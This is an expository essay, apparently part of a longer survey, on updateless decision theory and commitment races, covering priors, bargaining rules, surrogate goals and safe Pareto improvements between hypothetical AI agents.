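Demski makes his central argument in a dialogue with the imaginary critic. Suppose we have discovered exactly what people value, can build an updateless machine to pursue it, and only have to choose the machine's prior. The critic wants it to have our own prior, because a broader one would make it sacrifice things we care about for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it turn down bargains that we would have endorsed, such as Omega's.

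These are the two failures Kokotajlo described. Using "our own prior" seems like a sensible way to avoid both, but nobody knows exactly what their own prior is, so the critic proposes that the machine study people and estimate it. Demski then asks whether the machine should be updateless about that estimate.

Suppose we have narrowed the human prior to two candidates and can't tell which is ours, but the machine will be able to. One candidate is so bad that if the machine gave the two even odds and never updated, it would cause a catastrophe by the other's standards. The critic agrees that the machine should find out which candidate is correct and act on that one alone. Demski replies that people are in the same position as the machine, because we are still working out which prior to use, and so we should update as we learn more about it.

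He prefers to speak of the correct prior, roughly the one we would endorse on reflection, because the question isn't just what some person happens to believe. When we say that Omega's coin is fair, for instance, we seem to mean more than that somebody gives it even odds. Demski suggests that a coin is fair for an agent if the agent can naturally see the toss as one of a long series that comes up heads about half the time and has no other pattern the agent could exploit.

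In some cases, this divides the agent's knowledge fairly clearly. The agent keeps what it has learned about the odds it should have started with and sets aside what it has learned about how things turned out. The adult who believed as a child that strangers use crooked coins can correct that prior and pay Omega. Alice can use a sound survey of how predictors treat people who never give way. One of the three people who first proposed open-minded updatelessness commented that they had always meant to allow such revisions, which come from reflecting on how to set a prior.

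But a single observation can count as both kinds of knowledge. When K demanded two-thirds of the fuel, N learned what K had done, and it also had reason to raise its estimate of how many agents commit from 15 per cent to 30. If that estimate belongs to the correct prior, N should keep the revision and give in. Demski's argument explains why an agent would want to learn about its prior, but an opponent can supply some of the lessons. (Martín Soto also doubts that any update, even of this kind, can be known to be safe.)

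The critic has a further reason for staying with the original prior, based on an argument by Ben Levinstein. When an agent compares possible sets of beliefs by how well it expects to do if it acts on them, its own beliefs tend to come out best. An agent would then never want to replace its prior. Demski answers that this holds only if the agent can spell out the alternatives in full. You can think that a weather forecaster's probabilities are better than yours without knowing what they are. In symbols, you then have

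P(*X* | Q(*X*) = *y*) = *y*

where P gives your probabilities and Q the forecaster's. On hearing that the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent, you put it at 70 per cent too.

The critic points out that this is ordinary updating on what the forecaster says, and needs no change of prior. An updateless agent could plan for it by adopting a policy of acting on the forecaster's figures. Demski replies that to make such a plan, the agent has to represent all the ways the better beliefs might turn out, which it may be unable to do if they are at least as complicated as its own. He doesn't want to rely on this argument alone, because it would leave the original theory as the ideal and make learning only a concession to agents' limited capacity.

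### Puppies and rainbows

The commenter cousin_it doubted that the machine needed to update at all. Suppose there are two envelopes. Opening one gains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. An ordinary updateless machine whose prior implies that the calculation is reliable will do the calculation and open the right envelope, without changing its prior. If it has no time to calculate, it will leave both envelopes alone, since picking one at random would lose $4,950 on average.

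Demski answered with an example about values, which he later developed in *Geometric UDT* (2025). People are building a superintelligent machine and aren't sure whether they value rainbows or puppies. The odds are even. The machine will be able to tell within seconds of being switched on. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 to them and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and one full of rainbows is worth nothing.

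The machine has four simple policies. The left column gives their expected values, and the right column gives their expected values after a change in what people value.

| Policy | Only one's own world matters | Both worlds matter |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

On the left, the machine does best by finding out what people value and making it, so cousin_it is right. On the right, people also care about what fills the universe where the other hypothesis about human values is true. If they value puppies, they want puppies to fill the rainbow-lovers' universe as well as their own, and the same goes for rainbows. A policy of always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, or 100 on average. Making what people value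 still averages 95. The machine therefore fills the universe with rainbows, even when it knows that the people around it love puppies and will get nothing they want.

This can happen even if people care less about the other world than about their own. If a rainbow or puppy in the other world counts for a fraction *c* of one in their own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + *c*), while making what people value is still worth 95. The machine therefore stops responding to what it learns once *c* is above 0.9, which is a lot of concern for a world one doesn't live in. The threshold is lower when the two goods are more unequal in value. If a universe of puppies were worth only 10, making what people value would be worth 55, and the threshold would fall to 0.1.

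A forum user called Diffractor named such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". People who value puppies live in only one world, but they can still care what happens in another, because one world can contain facts about another. Somebody might simulate the rainbow-lovers' world in detail, or mathematics might contain a description of it. Anyone who cares what happens in such a simulation or description has nosy values. Beliefs can also connect the worlds. If Omega creates or destroys real puppies depending on what the machine does among rainbow-lovers, then puppy-lovers have reason to care what the machine does there. Lizard World works in the same way, because what happens there depends on what the agent does on Earth.

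Demski considered giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but he thinks human values may well be nosy. This is plausible, since most people who hate torture would also hate it in a society that had come to approve of it.

### Letting possible worlds bargain

In the 2024 essay, Demski had suggested another way to stop one hypothesis from dominating the others, an idea he credits to Garrabrant and Diffractor. The agent treats the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a negotiation and follows the policy they would agree on. Each hypothesis's weight then depends on the bargain, so the agent might not give heads and tails equal weight even when the coin is fair.

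He illustrated this with a mugging in which Omega visits five times about the same toss and the agent starts with $500. The agent picks the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. This is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero.

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
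| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

So the agent pays twice and then stops, which fits the feeling that some payments are reasonable but an endless series isn't. Demski hoped that bargaining would also justify ignoring the lizards as too greedy. He called all this hand-wavy. One weakness is that the tails side has nothing to gain from paying Omega, so if it could insist on the $500 it would have by refusing, it would never agree to pay.

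*Geometric UDT* replaces the sketch with a definite rule, and makes exactly that change to the disagreement point. If the hypotheses can't agree, the agent does what an ordinary updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy π with the largest product, over all hypotheses *h*, of

E(U | *h*, π) − E(U | *h*, updating policy)

Each factor is what a hypothesis gains compared with being served by a machine that updates. (A commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the left-hand column of the puppy example, the formula taken literally would favour making whatever people don't value. The rule needs the added condition that no hypothesis may lose.)

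With nosy puppy-lovers and rainbow-lovers, an updating machine makes whichever one people value. This policy is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. No other policy would raise one figure without lowering the other, so the machine keeps to this one and has therefore learned what people value.

Outcomes can be better under both hypotheses when there is something to trade. Suppose the rainbow-lovers' universe could hold puppies worth 300 to anyone who values them, and the puppy-lovers' universe could hold rainbows worth 300 to anyone who values them. An updating machine still provides only 100 or 90. A machine following Demski's rule makes puppies in the rainbow-lovers' universe and rainbows in the puppy-lovers' universe, which provides 300 under each hypothesis. An ordinary updateless machine would make the same exchange. The two machines differ only when raising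 the average would make the outcome worse under one hypothesis.

Demski describes the result as a choice between two priors. The honest prior contains the agent's real probabilities, and the fair prior contains the weights that justify the bargain. In the nosy example, the honest prior gives each hypothesis one half. Lowering the weight on rainbows slightly, to 9/19 (about 47 per cent), is enough to prevent the catastrophe for puppy-lovers. Always making rainbows, always making puppies and making what people value then all score about 94.7, so an updateless agent is free to make what people value.

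### Is always making rainbows a mistake?

Some commenters thought there was no catastrophe to prevent. They argued that if each hypothesis assigns outcomes the same value in every universe, the machine has no reason to find out which universe it is in, and should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if people really were half in favour of rainbows and half in favour of puppies. But he had in mind people who have definite values and don't yet know what they are. He said his rule serves those people's true values better.

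That last claim is true when Demski's machine is compared with one that updates, since the bargain leaves people no worse off under any hypothesis. It is false when his machine is compared with the one that always makes rainbows. If people turn out to value rainbows in both worlds, that machine gives them 200 and Demski's gives them 100. Under his rule, people accept an average of 95 instead of 100 and are sure of getting at least 90. Someone building a machine that can never be corrected might well accept that, but it is a reason to be cautious about the average, and Demski hasn't shown that maximising the average is wrong. He acknowledged that the disagreement came down to whether an agent should always follow its explicit estimate of expected value.

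The rule also works badly when some hypotheses are opposites. Suppose the machine gives a little probability to the hypothesis that people hate puppies exactly as much as they love them under the puppy hypothesis. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so neither can gain under a permitted policy, and the product is always zero. The machine is then indifferent between updating and any improvement on it, even one that leaves both of these hypotheses unaffected. In Lizard World, opposites might have helped by cancelling out, but here, if the set of hypotheses is so broad that each has its opposite, no improvements are left. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. He suggests that the bargain might include only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, large enough that it almost certainly contains the true human values, but he hasn't worked out how to choose it.

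### Which facts count as questions of value

To use Demski's rule, an agent has to divide its prior into hypotheses, and its conduct depends on how it does so. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the loss under tails is enough to veto the payment, and the agent refuses Omega. If both are in a single hypothesis, the agent averages over them and pays. Alice faces the same choice. If "normal predictor" and "crazy predictor" are separate hypotheses, she gives way however unlikely the crazy predictor is, because standing firm against it instead of swerving loses 9. If they belong to one hypothesis, she stands firm whenever fewer than one predictor in ten is crazy.

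Near the end of *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski briefly suggests drawing the lines according to the agent's moral uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about what it cares about. An agent with no such uncertainty has only one hypothesis and is fully updateless. For an agent that treats every fact as bearing on what it cares about, each possible world is a separate party, and the agent updates on everything. Most agents would fall in between. Demski allows an agent to refuse Omega if it wants money only in the real world, because the result of the coin flip then bears on what it cares about.

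This suggestion gives a good result for the woman whom Omega asked to take money from a children's hospital for the sake of the cruel person she might have become. Kindness and cruelty are rival hypotheses about what to value, and the exchange would be a loss by the standards of kindness, so she refuses. But the woman who chose forests over reefs also refuses, no matter how little forests would lose or how much reefs would gain.

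In the same essay, Demski describes the need for a prior as a real disadvantage of updateless decision theory, one that ordinary theories avoid. He suggests that an agent might keep two sets of probabilities, its current beliefs and its best estimate of the prior it should use. The agent could then revise that estimate as it learns, which Demski describes as a form of open-minded updatelessness. He says that his picture of moral uncertainty isn't completely worked out and that he isn't certain of the details.

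One of the missing details matters a great deal for Alice. She can still resist threats if she decides that the type of predictor she faces is irrelevant to what she values. But a frightened Alice could equally say that she cares only about the world she is really in, where the other car isn't going to turn, and Demski's suggestion so far gives no reason to think she is wrong.

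## Whether a general rule exists, and how agents could manage without one

Each proposal so far has handled some cases well but needed an input it didn't supply, such as a date to go back to or a decision about which facts bear on an agent's values. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on how updateless agents should treat mathematical facts, argued in 2024 that this was inevitable. He thinks no rule can determine for every agent which of its knowledge to keep.

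### Learning everything and choosing afterwards

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. Although knowing a fact doesn't force anyone to act on it, the agent still needs a procedure for deciding which facts to use. If the procedure draws on everything the agent has learned, opponents can influence the agent through it, and the agent is no better committed than before. If the procedure ignores what the agent has learned, the agent had to choose it in ignorance and may have chosen badly.

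Suppose there is some fact that an agent could use in bargaining. With honest partners, it gains 10 by being ready to use the fact. With exploiters, who take advantage of anyone ready to use it, the agent loses 10. If it ignores the fact, it neither gains nor loses. It should therefore use the fact if more than half of its partners are honest. It could investigate how many are, but an exploiter that foresees how the agent will treat the results may arrange for them to look reassuring. So the agent must first ask whether it is safe to rely on the investigation, which is the same kind of question again. At some point it has to act on odds it hasn't checked. (Alice could rely on her survey of how predictors treat firm drivers only because she already believed that no predictor could change its findings by daring her.)

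Demski asked for a principled way to find a stage of reasoning that is neither too chaotic nor too well informed. According to Soto, these terms just mean having updated on too little and too much, respectively. An agent could know exactly which information to use only if it had already updated on everything by thinking long and hard, or if it had "lucked into the right prior without thinking".

The difficulty would disappear if the agent could foresee how each fact would matter. Soto imagines someone who knows that the trillionth digit of pi will be useful only if a quiz show host asks about it. This person can commit to computing the digit for the host and then forgetting it at once, so they can still pay Omega in a counterfactual mugging that depends on the same digit. Real agents seldom know which situations they will meet, or even what there is to learn.

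An agent also cannot inspect all the possible rules. Soto describes a commitment as a set of facts to ignore, so three facts allow eight commitments, and a hundred facts allow more than 10³⁰. In practice, the agent would have to adopt a program that sorts facts into those to keep and those to ignore, without having seen how it sorts most of them. The agent could study the program first, but finding out how the program treats a fact may reveal what the agent wanted to ignore.

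Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory, a forerunner of updateless decision theory, objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but argued that the agent must decide from its prior which facts to let affect its actions, and can get this wrong.

Soto argues informally that for any rule about what to keep, we can imagine a world where agents are punished for following it, as No-mega punishes those who would pay Omega. But we can also imagine worlds where the past is a terrible guide to the future, and nobody concludes that people should stop learning from experience. A rule that worked in our world would be good enough. Soto accepts this, and told a commenter that the problem might be solvable for particular priors. He would rather study the beliefs and surroundings that people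 actually have than look for a formal rule that covers every agent.

### More stages, or a better prior

Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage that decides how to use the early one. For example, the agent that chose its policy at about stage 14 would first decide, at about stage 3, how to make that choice.

Soto grants that extra stages can help, and had used some in his own work. Each gives the agent another chance to keep harmful information away from its policy. But the agent now makes its first decision at stage 3, when it has had even less time to become sensible, and it may mistakenly rule out information it needs at stage 14. Someone also still has to decide how fast *f* should grow.

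Soto makes a similar objection to Demski's idea that an agent should learn which prior is correct. He asks what would stop others from punishing an agent for that update. The agent's opinion of its own prior is part of the world, so others can predict it and try to change it. K's demand changed N's estimate of how many agents commit, even though K wasn't trying to change it.

Demski replied that he was comfortable assuming nobody exploits this kind of learning, so long as the resulting theory copes "somewhat sanely" when somebody does. That is a normal way to start a theory, but the cases that prompted Kokotajlo's question involve such exploitation.

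### Paying for some weeks and not others

Demski also argued that an agent does not have to choose permanently between the two approaches and can get some of the benefit of each. If Omega asks for payment every week over the same coin flip, the agent can pay ten times and then stop. It loses at most 1,000 dollars, and its policy has an expected value of 49,500 dollars under the prior.

Soto answered that with five cakes you can eat some and keep the others, but you can't do both with any one of them. Likewise, in any given week, the agent either pays or refuses. Demski couldn't see what they disagreed about, since his claim had been about several cakes. He added that an agent choosing at random could even eat part of a single cake and keep the rest, though he thought this was a quibble.

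Soto and Demski still disagree about how much theory can achieve. Soto thinks Demski is looking for results about how to design any AI for any environment, and that no such results exist. Demski replies that all theoretical work starts from simplifying assumptions, and that its main conclusions often still hold under more realistic ones, much as Newtonian gravity and general relativity make mostly the same predictions. Neither offers a test that would settle the disagreement.

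Demski's compromise suits an agent that makes many similar decisions with modest stakes. A driver who plays Chicken only once can't stand firm in some weeks and give way in others, but she can choose at random, which matters more than Demski's remark suggests.

### Splitting ten dollars

Yudkowsky believes that commitment races occur only between agents who will "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. His example is a game in which two players can share $10 but get nothing unless they agree. He considers $5 each to be fair. If the other player insists on $6, he gives in with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6, or $5, and would have done better to ask for $5 in the first place. For any larger demand of *D* dollars, he gives in with a probability just under 5/*D*:

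| Demand | Chance that he gives in, just under | The other player expects, just under | He expects, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

An opponent can't get around this by committing sooner, because the policy responds only to the size of the demand. Yudkowsky also doesn't retaliate against people who ask for too much, and says he is "not locked into warfare" with someone who demands $6.

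The same idea helps Alice, for whom we have so far compared only two simple policies. Suppose that when a predictor dares her, she drives on with probability *r* and otherwise swerves. Assume that normal predictors value the outcomes as she does, and can foresee *r* but not what she will do on the day. A normal predictor loses 10*r* on average by daring her and 1 by swerving, so it swerves as long as *r* is above one in ten. Only crazy predictors then dare her, and against them she loses about 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If a share *p* of predictors are crazy, she loses about 1.9*p* per game:

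| Share of crazy predictors | Standing firm | Giving way | Driving on one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | −0.095 |
| 30% | −3 | −1 | −0.57 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | −0.95 |

The random policy is best in every row and beats giving way until *p* reaches about 53 per cent. Alice therefore no longer has to know whether *p* is 5 per cent or 30, an estimate that her record of dares and her fear could easily distort.

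She does need to know how much the other driver would lose in a crash. If normal predictors lose only 2, she has to drive on more than half the time to deter them. She then loses about 5.5*p*, which is worse than giving way if *p* is 30 per cent. And she must still carry out the policy, which means driving on one time in ten against a predictor she knows is crazy.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents who follow Yudkowsky's policy would avoid most of the trouble. But he pointed out that they aren't consequentialists in his sense, because somebody who cared only about the outcome would rather have $4 than nothing. He worried that people might build consequentialist AIs, because the standard accounts of rationality recommend reasoning that way.

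### Whose idea of fairness

Soto objects that the policy needs an idea of fairness before it can start. Suppose Yudkowsky's opponent sincerely thinks she should have $6, and punishes people according to how far their idea of fairness is from hers. She hopes they will adapt to her, just as Yudkowsky hopes his opponents will adapt to him. Soto finds her reasoning somewhat less attractive than Yudkowsky's, but sees no guarantee that other minds will agree.

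Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to adopt policies that give nobody a reason to be more sophisticated than they are, so he denied that superintelligences would compete to be the more sophisticated player, with the winner taking $9. Soto replied that wanting to play this way is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and asked why all superintelligences should share it. A young superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and will adapt to whatever it does, which would give it good reason to be stubborn.

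The two AIs with the fuel show what happens if both accept Yudkowsky's policy but not his standard. N thinks K is entitled to 5. When K demands 6.67, N gives in with a probability just under 5/6.67, or three in four. K and N then expect about 5 each. This is far better than their earlier war, but one meeting in four still ends with nothing for either, although both are trying to be fair.

Soto doubts that we can assume superintelligences will find some way round this that people can't see. He thinks the assumption is sound for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at the board game Go. But beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier as you improve, and he suspects that bargaining is similar, because cleverer agents also find cleverer ways to claim a bit more. In an exchange with Wei Dai, Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and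 said he had been describing properties that a solution should have. Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, could not see how to turn the policy for one game into a decision theory, even informally.

Agents could at least make small disagreements less destructive. In a scheme from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, two agents each commit to a share of a pie without looking at what the other has claimed. An agent that claims 51 per cent destroys whatever the other takes above 49. It also destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. If both claim 51 per cent, they end up with 47 each. By the same rule, they get 35 each if both claim 55, and 20 each if both claim 60. Without the extra destruction, an agent could safely claim 70 per cent in case the other had claimed only 30.

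The post offered this as a reason not to worry about commitment races, but its writer soon noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent does better by making an exception for opponents who committed before they knew about the exception. The exception can't have encouraged those opponents to commit, and yielding to them avoids a fight. But if agents generally make this exception, the ones who commit earliest and think least do best, so agents again have a reason to rush to commit.

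### Commitments with exceptions

If N had known of both bargaining solutions, it could have avoided its war by committing to tolerate either one. But opponents who could foresee this would then have demanded 6.67 and called it fair, including some who would otherwise have settled for 5.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay proposed a commitment that leaves the agent's beliefs to be filled in later. When two agents meet, they use whatever each knows by then to agree on a model of the world, and apply an accepted bargaining solution to it. N's early guess that only one agent in ten had committed would then do no harm, because N would replace it before acting. The commenter admitted that agents would still have to decide in advance which bargaining solutions and which ways of agreeing on a model to accept.

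Kokotajlo asked about agents who are otherwise reasonable but don't want to agree on a model. The commenter suggested another exception, under which the agent follows the procedure unless the other side's reasons persuade a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that produces and examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked this, provided the module reasons about general principles. If it instead chose the answer that would lead to the best results given the agent's current expectations, it would be a coward or a bully itself.

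Another commenter wanted an escape clause for when an agent realises it had failed to think of something. The clause couldn't cover every new belief, or the agent's threats wouldn't be credible. The agent might also have no time to use it. For example, someone haggling over a used car can say that the offer lapses if the other side thinks for more than ten steps of computation. A predictor might also simulate an agent for only 100 steps and never find out that the agent saw its mistake on the 101st.

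Exceptions to a commitment can also encourage the demands they are meant to deal with. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed. But an AI known to back down gives others a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

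### Rules against being exploited

By the time Kokotajlo discussed the matter with Dai, he suspected that no simple algorithm of the kind decision theorists study would do well among many different agents who learn about one another and make commitments over a long period. He thought the top 10% of humans, and perhaps even the top 90%, might outperform any such algorithm, though he still hoped this was wrong.

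He suggested looking at less tidy ways of deciding. One was to give an ordinary agent that maximises expected value a rule against being exploited. The agent would use a built-in classifier to judge whether each situation it imagines would count as exploitation, and would avoid actions that led to situations that did. The agent could use everything it knows and wouldn't have to imagine an earlier self.

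The classifier might miss a cleverly designed demand, or make the agent turn down good deals. Kokotajlo was not very worried about missed demands, because an opponent able to simulate the agent in enough detail to find one could probably beat it anyway. The agent could also revise the classifier as it learned more about ethics, as long as it applied the classifier to its thinking about ethics too.

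Kokotajlo expects rules of this kind to be common. Humans have inherited many from evolution and culture, and AIs will probably pick some up during development. The more agents have such rules, the less a bully gains. In the ten-dollar game, a bully who insists on $9 does better than one who accepts $5 only if more than five in nine opponents give in. Kokotajlo also noted that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries. But he credited this to governments that suppress it, so the example supports policing more than private rules against paying.

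Dai thought humans were poor models for resisting threats. He said people give in to baseless threats of hell, and governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learned from humans or deferred to them might be no better. A superintelligent exploiter could also do much more damage than a human, since it could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that deferred to humans would be only about as good as humans at resisting threats, but thought that AIs that merely learned from humans could surpass them.

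DiGiovanni objected that a rule against exploitation protects an agent only from opponents who adapt to it. A bully might reason that compromise would reduce its bargaining power, and adopt its own rule against ever being fair. Kokotajlo replied that such a bully would gain nothing from a firm opponent, so this wouldn't be exploitation, although the opponent might still get "nasty things done" to it. DiGiovanni accepted the definition but pointed out that it made the guarantee trivial, because anyone who never gives in to bullies is safe from exploitation in this sense, including a driver who refuses to give way and dies in the crash.

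Such a classifier would give Alice little help. Only a normal predictor's dare counts as exploitation, and she can't tell the two types of predictor apart when she sees the car, so the classifier would have to rely on an estimate of how common each type is.

### A delay before commitments bind

If agents go wrong by committing too soon, giving them time to change their minds might help. The Boomerang protocol, devised during a research training programme in AI safety, does this with a shared system for recording commitments, such as the Ethereum network or an international body. Each commitment stays provisional for a fixed time after an agent publishes it, and within that time the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. An agent can make its decision depend only on the decisions of agents that committed before it.

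In the designer's example of Chicken, both drivers lose 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to driving straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Each has a minute to reconsider. Bob submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice does not, and Alice decides to keep her commitment. When they open the decisions, Bob's commitment lapses and he swerves.

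Bob could have sealed a decision to drive on regardless. But Alice can't see the sealed decision, so it wouldn't deter her in this game, and if she kept her commitment he would lose 100 instead of 20. To stop him from telling her, the protocol lets anybody who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment.

A further rule allows them to bargain during the delay. Bob might offer to declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. If she accepts, he loses 1 instead of 20, and she gains 11 instead of 10. K and N could use such a delay to discover that they mean different things by bullying.

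The designer thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system, since agents could make binding commitments elsewhere. Bob might also drive on to build a reputation for ruthlessness that would help him in later games. Or he could announce his decision and have a trusted middleman seal it, so that nobody else could prove they knew what was inside.

Agents still race to publish first, although they no longer have to finish thinking before they enter the race. The seal also doesn't help against a predictor that can work out what Bob will decide. Boomerang therefore suits parties who meet, exchange messages and share a clock. It is less useful to an agent facing Omega, or to two AIs that respond to simulations of each other.

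### Agreeing on a cheaper way to fail

Agents who can't agree on what is fair may still agree that they would rather avoid war. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with.

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of an AI they will build together. The first demands a 50 per cent share. The second demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Each keeps its demand but adds a clause under which, if the other has a similar clause and their demands clash, both will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. This removes the worst outcome without either agent conceding anything. Similarly, two agents could agree to simulate a war and accept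 the result.

A surrogate goal works by giving an opponent something harmless to threaten. Parfit's former slave, for instance, might first have made himself care slightly more about a sheet of paper than about his own life. The bomber would then do better to threaten the paper, since this threat is at least as frightening and he can carry it out without harming himself. When the bomber forgetfully demands the coconut, the former slave refuses as before, the bomber burns the paper, and both men survive.

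These arrangements don't require the parties to agree on which knowledge an imagined earlier self should have, but each party still has to want to take part. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) summarises a 2024 result: if agents are transparent enough to each other, each plausibly has an interest in adopting a fallback that guarantees everyone an outcome at least as good as the trade they like least. If the only trades available to K and N are the two bargaining solutions, K is then guaranteed at least 5 and N at least 6.67. They could do this by giving K half the fuel and N a third and leaving the rest unused, which is wasteful but much better than fighting.

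However, the fallback also changes how they bargain. Without it, K and N each had a reason to wait, because both would get nothing if both committed. With it, K gets 5 if N commits, whatever K does, and does better by committing if N waits. N's position is similar. Neither has anything to lose by committing, so both do, and they end up with 5 and 6.67, less than the 5.83 and 8.33 they could have expected if both had waited.

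An agent that foresees this may refuse the fallback. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure it. Under participation independence, each agent makes the demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would refuse. An agent might demand 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most of them to accept a fallback, even though it would have demanded only 50 per cent from someone it knew would refuse. That agent could meet the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni thinks it is an open question which condition agents need.

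Both conditions bring back a small version of hypothetical pre-commitment, because the agent has to work out what it would have demanded if one fact had been different. This is easier than Kokotajlo's original problem, since everyone knows which fact to change. But an agent that has relied on fallbacks for twenty years may have made many other decisions because of them, and it would have to imagine how those would have changed too. DiGiovanni also notes in a June 2025 essay that agents who can't read each other's programs may disagree about what one of them would have done.

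The 2024 result assumes that agents commit independently of each other and can verify what the others would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the independence assumption may be unnecessary. He also says that one of the published algorithms needs repair, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, since an agent that already knows threats can't really hurt it may make reckless demands. Agents could also rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

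### Leaving the bargaining to a wiser successor

In his discussion with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni said the most promising approach was to put safeguards like these in place and mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs. Kokotajlo added that those AIs could put off the choice. Until they found a better way to bargain, they might keep learning about the world in general while avoiding detailed thought about what particular opponents were likely to commit to.

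In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how an agent could do this in steps. It can bind itself to a few limits early, such as never accepting less than half, and settle the rest later. It can hand later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal. It can also close the channels through which it would learn of an opponent's commitments, so that the opponent gains nothing by committing first. This last step is risky because the opponent may do the same, and each may then commit without seeing the other's commitment. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AIs will converge on the same decision theory or have accurate expectations about one another.

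An agent that waits for a wiser successor must have some idea of what wisdom is. In the June 2025 essay, DiGiovanni imagines two copies of a highly capable, well-intentioned AI discussing how to deal with distant civilisations. One suggests acting on the most reasonable beliefs and decision theory, and the other asks what makes them reasonable. Eventually they decide to look up what their developers thought and idealise it, then realise they don't know what "idealise" means. DiGiovanni worries that no test of results can show which answers to such questions are correct, so the first AIs could pass mistaken attitudes on to all their successors.

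He considers extending open-minded updatelessness to cover improvements of every kind, including better philosophy. An agent would then do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the outset. For instance, someone who fears conflict might have resolved to accept any offer above 20 per cent because she had never heard of Yudkowsky's policy. She could switch to that policy once she learned of it, if her wiser self would have chosen it from the start.

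But to make this commitment, the agent has to describe its wiser self. If it describes a self with all its current hypotheses and its current principles for choosing a prior, and later decides that priors are the wrong way to think about uncertainty, it remains bound to the choices of someone who still believed in them. If it leaves the description open, it can revise its idea of wisdom later, but an opponent with a car or a bomb can try to influence those revisions.
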